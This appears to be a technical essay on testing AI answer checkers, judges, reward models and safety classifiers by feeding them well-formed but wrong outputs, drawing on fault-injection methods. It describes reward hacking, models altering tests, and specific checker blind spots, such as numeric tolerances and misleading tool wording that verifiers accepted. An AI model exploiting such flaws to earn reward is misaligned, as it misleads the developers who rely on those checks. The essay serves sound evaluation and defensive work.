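# Testing AI verifiers and reward models with well-formed but wrong inputs

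## Fault injection at an interface and the checkers it is applied to

Fault injection is a method of testing a system by deliberately introducing a defect and observing how the rest of the system responds. Engineers first used it on hardware in the 1970s, shorting connections on circuit boards, and later applied it to software. It is now also used on AI systems, where one component often checks another's output. For example, a program may compare a model's answer with an answer key, or a second model may grade an essay. Any component that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output is a *checker*, and the model that produced the output is the *upstream model*. To test a checker by fault injection, a tester gives it an output that has the right form but contains a known mistake, then records whether the checker accepts it. Most of the vocabulary and much of the technique come from software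 engineering.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

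Suppose a boiler's temperature sensor reports to a controller, and a programmer has left a line in the sensor's code that subtracts 50 from any reading above 75. That line is a fault, and it stays dormant until a reading exceeds 75. When the water reaches 80 degrees, the fault becomes active and the sensor stores the number 30, which is an error. If the sensor sends 30 to the controller, the sensor has failed. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, if the sensor restarts before its next report, it loses the stored 30 and never sends it.

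An *interface* is the point at which one component hands its output to the next. In this example, the sensor passes on a *silent error*, which is an error that the component producing it does not signal. The sensor sends only a number, with no error code. Large systems also produce silent errors. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) put faults into OpenStack, an open-source platform for running cloud services, and the platform sometimes reported success for an operation that had left a resource unusable. This happened with seven of the 23 faults that a rule-based tool placed in the compute service. The researchers could detect these failures only because they tested the resource itself, for instance by writing to a storage volume and reading the data back.

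### Changing the code or changing the data

To test how a controller handles a broken sensor, a tester can edit the sensor's code and observe the effects (*code mutation*), or leave the code unchanged and replace the data the sensor sends to the controller (*interface error injection*).

Testers often inject errors at the interface rather than mutate a component's code, and Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) explain why in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*. Code mutation needs the source code, which a tester may be unable to get for a component bought from another company. Editing the compiled program instead is difficult, because a tool cannot always recognise the programmer's constructs in it. Code mutation also wastes experiments. If a changed line never runs, or its effect is lost inside the component, the experiment does not test the software that uses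 the component. Interface injection, by definition, produces an error at the interface in every experiment. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018) injected more than 10,000 faults into components of ten C and C++ programs, and only 31.8% of the experiments produced an error at the interface.

The drawback of this kind of injection is that the tester invents the errors. How closely they match errors that occur in use is called their *representativeness*, and it remains in doubt.

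When the upstream component is a language model, testers have little choice but to inject faults at the interface, where the model's output is text that anyone can edit. They can't change a line of code to make the model drop a minus sign in the third step of a derivation. They could train a model to make mistakes, but they would have little control over which mistakes it made, and many testers can reach the upstream model only through a company's servers.

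Tools for interface injection differ in what they inject. Natella and colleagues describe BALLISTA, which called 233 operating-system functions with values such as pointers to nonexistent memory and the largest representable number. Other tools return error codes. Jeffrey Voas and coworkers overwrote a variable with a value close to the original. The first two kinds of injection test whether a component handles plainly invalid input or an openly reported error. A value close to the original is much harder for the component to recognize as wrong, and this is the kind of injection that carries over to AI checkers.

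### A message with a checksum

Suppose the sensor's message has two bytes and a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message so that the receiver can detect damage. The first byte is the sensor's number, 12, and the second is the temperature, 80. The checksum is their sum, 92.

A tester changes 80 to 30 and leaves the checksum at 92. The controller adds 12 and 30, gets 42, and discards the message because the sum doesn't match the checksum. This shows that the integrity check works, but it doesn't exercise the code behind the check, which never ran.

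Now the tester changes 80 to 30 and recomputes the checksum, giving the message 12, 30, 42. The checksum is correct, so the controller accepts the message. But if the reading a second earlier was 79, a well-designed controller should still not act on this one, because a boiler does not cool by 49 degrees in a second. The second message tests whether the controller has such a plausibility check and whether the check works.

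The second message is *well-formed*, meaning it passes every format, schema and integrity check at the interface, whether or not its content is right. It is also the more realistic of the two for simulating a bug in the sensor. A noisy cable might deliver 12, 30, 92, but the faulty sensor computes its checksum from its own wrong reading and sends 12, 30, 42, which no integrity check can catch.

Recomputing one sum by hand is easy. Doing the same for a program whose file format nobody has documented is harder, and Wang, Wei and colleagues automated it in *TaintScope* (2010). Their tool is a fuzzer, which means that it generates large numbers of damaged inputs, feeds them to a program and watches for crashes. Ordinary fuzzers do badly against checksums, because a random change breaks the sum and the program drops the file early. TaintScope gets past the obstacle in four steps:

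1. It runs the program on a good file and tracks which input bytes influence which operations.
2. It compares runs on good and damaged files, looking for a branch in the program that always goes one way for the good files and always the other way for the damaged ones. Such a branch is usually the checksum test.
3. It forces that branch to go the way it goes for good files, and alters only the bytes that feed sensitive operations such as reserving memory.
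4. When an altered file crashes the program, it works out the checksum that the file should carry and writes it in, to see whether the file also crashes the program with its checksum test intact.

The checksum repair comes last because it is slow and few files need it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a 1,024-byte image file in which eight bytes hold the width and height. Very large values in those bytes make the program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random has little chance of hitting those eight, and would break the checksum if it did. The tool found 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, including Adobe Acrobat and Microsoft Paint.

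Wang and colleagues left out keyed hashes, which a tester cannot forge without the secret key. This is rarely an obstacle when testing a checker of language model output, because the format requirements are usually ones a tester can meet without a key, such as valid syntax or a clearly marked final answer.

A bigger difference between fuzzing a program and testing a checker is that the checker's tester has to know beforehand that the answer is wrong. Fuzzing can reveal a crash without a known correct result, but a checker that passes a wrong answer behaves exactly as it does when it passes a right one.

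### Grading the tester

Two techniques related to fault injection start from that kind of knowledge. In mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, a tester makes a small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or" in a condition, and runs the program's test suite on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The share of mutants killed measures the quality of the test suite rather than of the program.

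Some mutants cannot be killed by any test because the change does not affect what the program does. Similarly, an *equivalent edit* is meant to corrupt an output but leaves it correct, as when a tester replaces 1/2 with 0.5 in an answer. A checker should accept the edited answer, and a tester who overlooks the equivalence will wrongly count the acceptance as a checker error.

Error seeding measures how well a human tester finds bugs. Someone hides known bugs in a program, and the share the tester finds is used to estimate the share of real bugs found. If the tester finds 15 of 20 seeded bugs and 30 real ones, this suggests that the 30 are three quarters of the real total and about ten remain. The estimate is reliable only if seeded bugs are as hard to find as real ones. Gerald Weinberg, who described the practice in 1970, took it from air-defence radar rooms, where artificial events on the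 screen were used to keep operators alert and measure how many they caught.

De Rosa and colleagues distinguish mutation testing, which is used to check whether tests kill mutants, from fault injection, which is used to study how a defect affects a running system and whether the system detects and contains it. Testing an AI checker grades a tester, as mutation testing does, but it uses interface injection, a form of fault injection that corrupts data without changing any code.

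### The kinds of checker

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides the checkers developers use in training into programmatic verifiers, which run a fixed procedure, and learned evaluators, which are models.

The simplest programmatic verifier is the answer checker, which takes a model's response and a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, the program extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard notation and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference.

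A schema validator checks structured text, usually JSON (a notation of named fields and values), against a schema that lists the required fields and their types, and returns valid or invalid. Developers use validators on tool calls, the messages a model sends to ask another program to do something. A call that books a meeting for Thursday when the user asked for Tuesday still passes, because the schema only requires the date field to contain a proper date.

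Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, compare the results with the expected ones and return pass or fail. A function that is right on those inputs but wrong on others passes. Formal proof has a similar gap. The core of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the statement may not be the problem its author meant to pose.

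Learned evaluators are used when no fixed procedure will work. A language-model judge receives the task and the response, often with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a grade, a verdict on each criterion or a choice between two responses. When the upstream model is an agent, which acts through tools over many steps, the judge may also need evidence of what the agent did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge named SAURON that can search the log of the agent's actions and the files and records it left behind, and that marks each criterion MET or UNMET. In one of the paper's examples, the agent saved a spending report that listed the Amazon total in the right place but gave it as $1,147, when the total in the account data it had retrieved was $1,832.48.

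A reward model returns a number, and developers typically train it on human judgments of which response is better. An outcome reward model scores the whole response, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so someone has to decide how to combine the step scores. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which adding them up encouraged models to exploit highly rewarded intermediate steps. Giving the lowest score the most weight reduced the problem.

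The last kind, the output classifier, screens for content that a policy forbids. It receives a response, often with the prompt, and returns a label. In *ExpGuard* (2026), for example, the instructions supply a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, and require the answer "safe" or "unsafe". *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) adds finer labels, including 14 categories of harm and a label for refusals. If its classifier labels a response as a refusal, the final verdict is automatically "safe". Many output classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, decide only after reading the complete response, a design that *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls post-hoc. For an output classifier, a "wrong" response is one that breaks the policy, even if it is fluent and accurate.

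Some systems use the checker's verdict as a filter, to block an unsafe reply before the user sees it or to discard a bad example from a training set. Benchmarks add up the verdicts to get the model's score. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is used as a reward. The model generates responses, the checker scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

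Training is where an undetected error can do the most damage, because the model learns from it. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward *r* with those of its group (leaving out a small constant in the denominator):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, the advantage *A*, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from a response. Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. A sound checker returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker also accepts the second answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Training now pushes the model towards the accepted wrong answer as strongly as towards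 the correct one, and towards the correct one less strongly than before. *Reward hacking* is when a model learns to earn high reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task.

### The shared question and the two meanings of "false positive"

All these checkers are tested as the boiler's controller was with the message 12, 30, 42, to see whether they reject wrong content when the form gives them no reason to. The parallel is looser for free text, which carries no checksum and often has no fixed format. But the problem with the first message, whose checksum still read 92, applies here too. A checker can reject an input for its form without evaluating its content. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator, which accepted none of them. It had failed to parse any of them, so the result does not show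 whether it can detect wrong content. The *engagement rate*, the share of test inputs that the checker parses and evaluates, was zero.

Well-formed wrong outputs test the conditions under which a working, untampered checker accepts an output. They don't test for verification runs that fail because of the infrastructure, or for models that alter the tests or the checking code, both of which Zhang and colleagues list as problems.

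"False positive" has two opposite meanings in these papers, depending on which verdict the author counts as positive. Ray, and Gupta and Joshi, count acceptance as positive, so a false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts. Sanayei and colleagues count UNMET as positive, so a false positive is a criterion that the agent met but the judge marked as unmet. Work on output classifiers generally uses the same convention as Sanayei and colleagues. It counts unsafe text as positive, so a false positive is a harmless reply labeled "unsafe". A false-positive rate of 5% can therefore mean that the checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs or that it rejects 5% of good ones.

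| What the checker does | Ray; Gupta and Joshi | Sanayei and colleagues; output classifiers | Effect in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong output | False positive | False negative | Lowers the detection rate |
| Rejects a correct output | False negative | False positive | Raises the false-alarm rate |

The terms in the last column avoid the word "positive". A *corrupted output* is a well-formed output that someone has deliberately made wrong, keeping a record of the error. Its *clean control* is the matching output without the error, which goes to the same checker for comparison. An *error family* is a group of corrupted outputs made with the same kind of edit. The *detection rate* is the share of corrupted outputs that the checker rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean controls that it rejects. *Net detection* is the detection rate minus the false-alarm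 rate. A checker that rejects everything has a net detection of zero, because both rates are 100%. In tests by Sanayei and colleagues, SAURON detected 97% of injected failures and flagged 2% of clean controls, for a net detection of about 95 percentage points.

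## Deciding what the checker should accept when outputs have no fixed format

The boiler's controller had an exact definition of a well-formed message: two bytes followed by their sum. Language-model output seldom has such a definition, so a tester must write down which outputs the checker should accept before corrupting any of them. This step is where testing a checker starts to differ from testing ordinary software.

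### Four layers of an output

Suppose a model has to work out how many tickets a theatre sold, and the right number is 32. It replies with a JSON record whose "answer" field contains the sentence "The theatre sold 32 tickets, including 24 before noon." Checking this reply involves four separate questions. *Origin* is where the text came from, and the evidence might be a role label marking it as the model's turn, a cryptographic signature, or an entry in the trace (the log of the run). *Syntax* is whether the record parses and has the fields its schema requires. *Extraction* is which part of the text counts as the answer. *Meaning* is whether that answer is right.

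Ordinary code can check origin and syntax without knowing how many tickets the theatre sold. Extracting the answer is harder. The temperature is always the second byte of the boiler's message, but the answer has no fixed position in the model's sentence, so a rule that takes the first number finds 32 and a rule that takes the last finds 24. The checker under test usually extracts the number and also decides whether it is right, so its verdict alone doesn't show whether it misread the reply or misjudged it.

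Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the rule for extracting answers can change a model's measured accuracy. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,319 school maths problems once, and Verma scored the same stored text with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for an equals sign or phrases such as "final answer", gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Two careful programmers would differ by less than this 36-point range, because the loose rule is a poor one. Even the 2.5-point difference between the better rules could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

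### Origin and truth

A valid signature shows who produced a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. If the faulty sensor had signed its message with its own key, the signature would have been valid even though the temperature it reported, 30, was wrong.

Genuine tool output can mislead a checker in the same way. Agents often see a tool's result only after code called a formatter has put it into words. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept a false answer fixed and changed only the formatter's wording. Verifiers accepted the false answer in 90 of 90 trials when the wording misrepresented the scope, completeness or uncertainty of the result, and in none when the wording was clear. A signature on the tool's message would have been equally valid in both cases. Wording about provenance mattered much less, with acceptances falling only from 18 in 30 to 14 in 30.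 In a control with 46 false answers, verifiers rejected every one only when they were given the missing facts and asked directly about correctness.

The tester therefore has to keep the evidence of origin valid and identical in the corrupted output and its clean control. If the tester edits a signed message but leaves the old signature, the surrounding software will discard it, much as the controller discarded the message whose sum was still 92. The tester has to insert the error before the signing step or sign again with a test key. Role labels should match too, since signs of authority can sway a language-model judge.

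### No parser defines "accepted"

When a tester fuzzes a program that reads image files, a file counts as well-formed if the program's parser accepts it. Free text has no such shared test. Each answer checker has its own rules, often undocumented, and a language-model judge has none in its code. A judge's verdict can also change with the form in which the tester asks for it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of Gemma-3-12B, which compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Whether this judge "accepts" the pair depends on the question and on a threshold, so the tester has to fix both before the test begins.

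Free text also allows many correct answers. A tester could list most ways of writing one half, but not most ways of explaining why the sky is blue. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, in which 38.5% of the responses were correct. The checkers had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. If a tester writes every clean control in the notation of the answer key, the test will miss all false alarms of this kind.

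### An audit of four answer checkers

A September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), shows how much checkers' undocumented rules for accepting answers can differ. Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop or a line break, preserve the mathematical meaning by construction, so a checker that rejects the result is wrong and nobody needs to adjudicate. Others, such as changing a whole number by one, alter the meaning, so a checker that accepts the result is wrong.

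Xin ran the rewrites through four checkers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of the open-source library math-verify. The default configuration reads LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics), and the other is restricted to plain expressions. The third checker was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies two strings and compares them. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

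Rejecting an interval is not an error if the checker was never meant to read interval notation. Xin therefore published a "contract matrix", a table of the forms each checker is meant to handle, and counted errors only within it. Deciding what belongs in the contract was, as Xin acknowledges, a judgement call. Xin left some forms out of the error count entirely because whether a checker should accept them depends on the specification. For two of these forms, acceptance of correct answers across three checkers ranged from 0% to 75% inside LaTeX's box command and from 0% to 100% in scientific notation.

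| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Engagement rate | Accepted among those evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The best and worst acceptance rates are about 41 points apart. Each rate covers only the forms in that checker's own contract, so the input sets differ somewhat, although Xin describes them as identical. On the full set of 31,266 correct rewrites, Xin's tables imply rates from about 42% to 87%, a gap of about 45 points, so the contract rule narrows the gap.

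Most of the math-verify failures came from whitespace and punctuation, which accounted for 93.0% of in-contract failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. Both configurations accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. These shares partly reflect the mix of tests, because half of the correct rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation. In the LaTeX configuration, set and interval notation failed about as often as whitespace and punctuation (37.5% against 37.2%), but there were only 634 such cases. Sets and intervals also make up only 0.1% of the answers in the source datasets, so Xin is probably right that tidying strings would help more than better parsing. How much more depends on how often models add a stray full stop, which the audit did not measure.

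The audit also found wrong answers that a checker accepted. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000:

$$|a - g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|$$

Here *g* is the reference answer and *a* is the model's answer. An error of 1 passes when *g* is 10,000 or more, so the cascade accepts 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers in that range and none of the 1,081 below it. The overall acceptance rate of 16% therefore depends on the mix of large and small numbers in the test, and a test with only small numbers would have missed the problem.

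### Rejected or unread

In the table, the cascade and the string normaliser have fairly similar acceptance rates, but they fall short for different reasons. The string normaliser evaluated every rewrite and wrongly rejected some. The cascade accepted every correct rewrite it evaluated but returned no verdict on the rest. Xin calls the share of inputs that receive a verdict "coverage", which corresponds to the engagement rate. Where a checker never engaged with a kind of input, Xin reports its error rate as "not applicable", not zero.

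This matters even more with corrupted outputs, because a failure to read one usually counts as a correct rejection. The JSON validator that read none of its 80 test cases is the extreme example. Ray also compared two maths checkers on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. Both accepted all 40 right answers, but the library math-verify also accepted ten wrong ones, while a checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none. However, math-verify could read 90 of the answers and the SymPy checker only 76. All the unread answers were wrong, so math-verify evaluated 50 of the 60 wrong answers and the SymPy checker 36. The SymPy checker may have accepted no wrong answers more because it could not read 24 of them than because it was better at detecting errors.

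A checker can also give a model credit for output it cannot read. Verma tested a reasoning model that wrote its tool calls in a format the scoring parser could not read. The model scored 10.5% on making the right call and 97.5% on making no call when no tool was appropriate, apparently because the parser counted any reply without a readable call as a decision not to make one. Verma discarded both scores as artefacts of the parser.

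The log of a test should distinguish outputs the checker accepted, outputs it evaluated and rejected, outputs it could not parse, and outputs in which it found no answer. It should also record what the system does when it has no verdict, since some systems default to rejection and others may default to acceptance. The judge audit in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists parse status and this fallback behaviour as things to measure separately from accuracy.

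### Separating format from content

An edit meant to change only the content of a text may also change its style. If a tester asks a language model to insert an error into an essay, the new version may also be shorter, more hesitant, or missing its headings. A judge that rejects it may be reacting to one of these changes rather than to the error.

The way to find out is to vary format and content separately, giving the checker right and wrong answers in a plain format and in an unusual one. Suppose it accepts them at these rates (the numbers are made up):

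| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain format | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| Unusual format | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Effect of format | 35 points | 15 points | |

The effect of content equals net detection, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. In the plain format, the checker detects 80% of wrong answers and raises false alarms on 5% of right ones, a difference of 75 points. In the unusual format, it detects 95% and raises false alarms on 40%, a difference of 55 points. The checker is therefore worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the unusual format, though someone who looked only at the detection rate would conclude the opposite.

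If a tester varies format and content together, the measured effect of content will be wrong for both formats. Comparing right answers in the plain format with wrong ones in the unusual format gives 95 minus 5, or 90 points, while the opposite pairing gives 60 minus 20, or 40 points. Within a single format, the difference between right and wrong answers is 75 points for the plain format (95 minus 20) and 55 for the unusual one (60 minus 5). Because the effect of content depends on the format, a report should give both of these within-format figures, not just their average of 65.

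The engagement rate helps to explain the weaker result. If the system rejects whatever the checker cannot read, then

$$P(\text{accept}) = P(\text{evaluated}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{evaluated})$$

Suppose the checker could read only two thirds of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones in the unusual format. Of those it read, it accepted 90% of the right answers and 7.5% of the wrong ones, a difference of 82.5 points. Its judgement would then be fine, and the extraction code would need fixing. If it had read every text and produced the same overall results, the fault would lie in its judgement.

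*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of this sort on judges of research ideas. A language model rewrote ideas from 600 papers. Some rewrites changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims. Others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea or introducing a logical flaw, and some changed both. When two versions differed in substance, judges gave the better one a higher score only 50.4% of the time. Ties counted against the judge, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The test also did not fully separate style from substance, because the "verbose" rewrites added detail, which a judge might reasonably reward.

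Ji and colleagues also warn against measuring sensitivity to style on its own. A judge that gives every text the same score is useless, even though it is completely insensitive to style.

A test of format needs another baseline, the same text submitted again unchanged. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) compared layout changes, such as extra blank lines, with paraphrases. On two of three benchmarks, judges matched the expected score less often after layout changes than after paraphrasing, and the researchers concluded that formatting is the bigger problem. The third benchmark showed the reverse. On one of the two benchmarks that support their conclusion, a set of school essays, judges matched the expected score in 35% to 52.5% of cases after layout changes. But they matched it in only 37.5% of cases when the text was resubmitted unchanged, so most of that inconsistency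 had nothing to do with layout. The samples were also small, with about ten texts per test.

### Constraining the format

One response to all this is to give the output a fixed format again, as the boiler's message had. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. *Constrained decoding* removes every token that would break a chosen grammar and rescales the rest:

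$$p_C(s_t) = \frac{p(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ valid}]}{Z_t}$$

Here $p(s_t)$ is the model's probability for token $s_t$ given the text so far, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the valid tokens. If the model finishes its output, the result parses. When the grammar reserves a field for a short answer, extracting the answer only requires reading that field.

A valid tool call can still book the wrong day. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of error "wrong answer, valid schema". In Verma's tests, forcing Qwen3-8B to follow a schema raised its share of valid tool calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two models that already wrote valid calls did not improve. The remaining errors are not a drawback for fault injection, because the tester needs well-formed wrong outputs.

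The main drawback of requiring a fixed format is that the upstream model may do worse, and researchers disagree about how much worse and why. Verma used 200 maths problems to separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Asking made little difference, and helped two of the three models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from ten models and four formats. In their open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, against 1.6 for enforcement. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing from the request. But one of them lost 59 points on maths when the researchers enforced an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholder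 text instead of doing the calculation.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison, with the same prompt and the same expected format on both sides. In their experiments on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under those conditions. They also offer a proof. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and suppose the grammar permits it. Its probability under constrained decoding is

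$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because each $Z_t$, taken along the correct answer, is at most 1. Removing invalid continuations can only leave more probability for the correct one.

The proof is sound, but it takes the model's reasoning as already written, so it does not cover a model that has to reason inside the JSON record. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect in that case indeterminate. The proof also assumes that exactly one string is correct and counts a right answer as wrong if the evaluation cannot extract it, so some of the benefit it describes comes from better extraction rather than better answers. Lee and colleagues also had trouble with extraction. Their code kept missing right answers embedded in markup, which made structured output seem to reduce accuracy more than it did, so they had a language model grade the maths instead. The studies do agree that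 the effect varies with the model and the format, so developers have to measure it on their own system.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting the model answer freely and then having it put the answer into the required format in a second pass. This roughly doubled the number of tokens, and the answer can change during the second pass. A schema also helps little with long answers, because the checker still has to interpret an essay placed in a field called "text".

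### Leaving the format free and testing across rewrites

The alternative is to let the model answer in any format and show the checker each right and wrong answer in several wordings. Its verdict should change with the content but not with the wording. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, which means checking that related inputs give suitably related results. Xin's audit applied it to answer checkers. *reWordBench* (2025) did the same for reward models, whose accuracy sometimes fell below chance when inputs were rewritten in ways that preserved their meaning or ranking.

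The difficulty is making sure that a rewrite preserves the meaning. Algebra guarantees this for a fraction, but program code is less safe than it seems. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) manually checked 39 supposedly meaning-preserving code transformations from four published projects and found that 23 changed what the code did. A tester who had trusted those 23 would have marked the checker wrong for detecting a real difference.

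Automatic checks can miss rewrites that change a program's behavior. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a meaning-preserving rewrite as one that behaves identically on every possible input, but in practice accepts one that gives the same results on the project's test suite, even if it fails on an untested input.

Ordinary prose has to be checked by a person or another language model. *Brittlebench* (2026) used both on rewritten benchmark questions. People and a model agreed 94% of the time on whether a rewritten question still had the same answer, but their ratings of paraphrase quality were only moderately correlated, at 0.45. A model that approves rewrites for a test of language-model judges may also miss the same errors as the judges, so some human review is hard to avoid. That review can take a lot of work. Dev and colleagues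 had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that their software had altered to break a rule.

Rewrites also multiply the number of runs. Testing a single error family with 100 corrupted outputs and their 100 clean controls, each in five wordings, takes 1,000 calls to the checker, and the test still covers only the wordings that someone thought to include.

The choice depends partly on who controls the upstream model. A developer who can set its output format can use a schema for short answers and tool calls, after a trial has measured how much the constraint degrades the outputs. The rewrites are then needed only for free text inside the fields. An outside tester usually has to work with whatever format the model produces.

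## Making corrupted outputs and confirming that they are wrong

After deciding what the checker should accept, the tester produces outputs it should reject, each with a matching output it should accept. Making an edit is quick; most of the work is showing that the edit made the output wrong, and only in the intended way.

### One word problem, four versions

Suppose the upstream model gets this problem. Four classes of 27 pupils are going on a trip with 9 teachers, but 12 pupils are ill and stay at home. Each bus seats 35 people and costs $200. How much do the buses cost? The model answers correctly, in five steps:

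1. There are 4 × 27 = 108 pupils.
2. Without the 12 who are ill, 108 − 12 = 96 pupils travel.
3. With the teachers, that makes 96 + 9 = 105 people.
4. At 35 seats a bus, 105 people need 3 buses.
5. At $200 a bus, 3 buses cost $600.

The tester edits step 2 and works out the later steps again from the new number.

| Version | Step 2 | People | Buses | Answer | Outcome checker should | Step checker should |
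|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 108 − 12 = 96 | 105 | 3 | $600 | Accept | Accept every step |
| Harmless rewording | "Take away the 12 at home: 108 − 12 = 96" | 105 | 3 | $600 | Accept | Accept every step |
| Error that carries | 108 − 12 = 98 | 107 | 4 | $800 | Reject | Reject step 2 |
| Error that disappears | 108 − 12 = 94 | 103 | 3 | $600 | Accept | Reject step 2 |

Both wrong counts are off by two and appear in the same sentence. Using 107 people changes the final answer because the school then needs a fourth bus, but using 103 doesn't, because the number of buses still rounds up to three.

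An outcome checker compares only the final answer with the answer key, so it should accept $600 even when step 2 reads 94. The same text is an equivalent edit for an outcome checker but a corrupted output for a step checker, so each item needs an expected verdict for each kind of checker. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes making such items in bulk by taking easy visual questions that several models consistently answer correctly and having a model insert one reasoning error while keeping the final answer right.

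The tester also needs a rule for how the step checker should judge the steps after the error. When step 2 reads 98, step 3 reads 98 + 9 = 107, which follows from step 2 but is the wrong number of people for the trip. The checker should accept step 3 if its task is to test whether each step follows from the ones before, but reject it if its task is to test whether each step is true of the problem. The tester can avoid choosing between these rules by scoring only whether the checker finds the first wrong step, which is step 2 under either rule.

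Recomputing the later steps serves the same purpose as recomputing the checksum in the boiler's message. If the tester changes 96 to 98 in step 2 but leaves "96 + 9 = 105" in step 3, a checker can detect the mismatch between the two lines without doing the subtraction. The item also then has two faults, because step 3 no longer follows from step 2.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automated this procedure for chains of logical deductions. They start from a chain that a theorem prover has verified, corrupt one step with a kind of error that fits the rule used there, and have the prover derive every later step from the corrupted one. If the supposedly wrong conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, they discard the item. Some errors, such as applying a rule backwards, can produce a statement that happens to be true, so for those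 they check instead that the step breaks the rule. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary language with the same background story and names, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning.

They also tested five language models on 100 of their chains. The best, Gemini 3.1, judged individual steps with 94.1% accuracy but located the first error with only 82.5% accuracy. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. The scoring rule can therefore change a step checker's result by a lot, so the tester should choose it before seeing any verdicts.

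### Choosing error families from recorded failures

The bus problem has one kind of error, wrong arithmetic. A full test needs several kinds, and the best place to find them is a log of what has gone wrong in use.

The labels in such a log may be too coarse to copy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and labeled 44 of them "incorrect verification". The underlying errors had five origins: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six pieces of information garbled in a handoff, four misread observations and two defective briefs. A checker has to trace where a claimed fact came from to catch a fabrication, but has to compare the brief with what the user asked for to catch a defective brief. A single family of "verification errors" would average over tasks that have little in common, so it is better to group failures by what a checker would have to look at.

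Some recorded failures come from the harness (the software that runs the agent) rather than the model. In almost half the runs in one part of a benchmark, the harness supplied the answer that the benchmark scored. A tester should remove such runs before deriving families from the rest.

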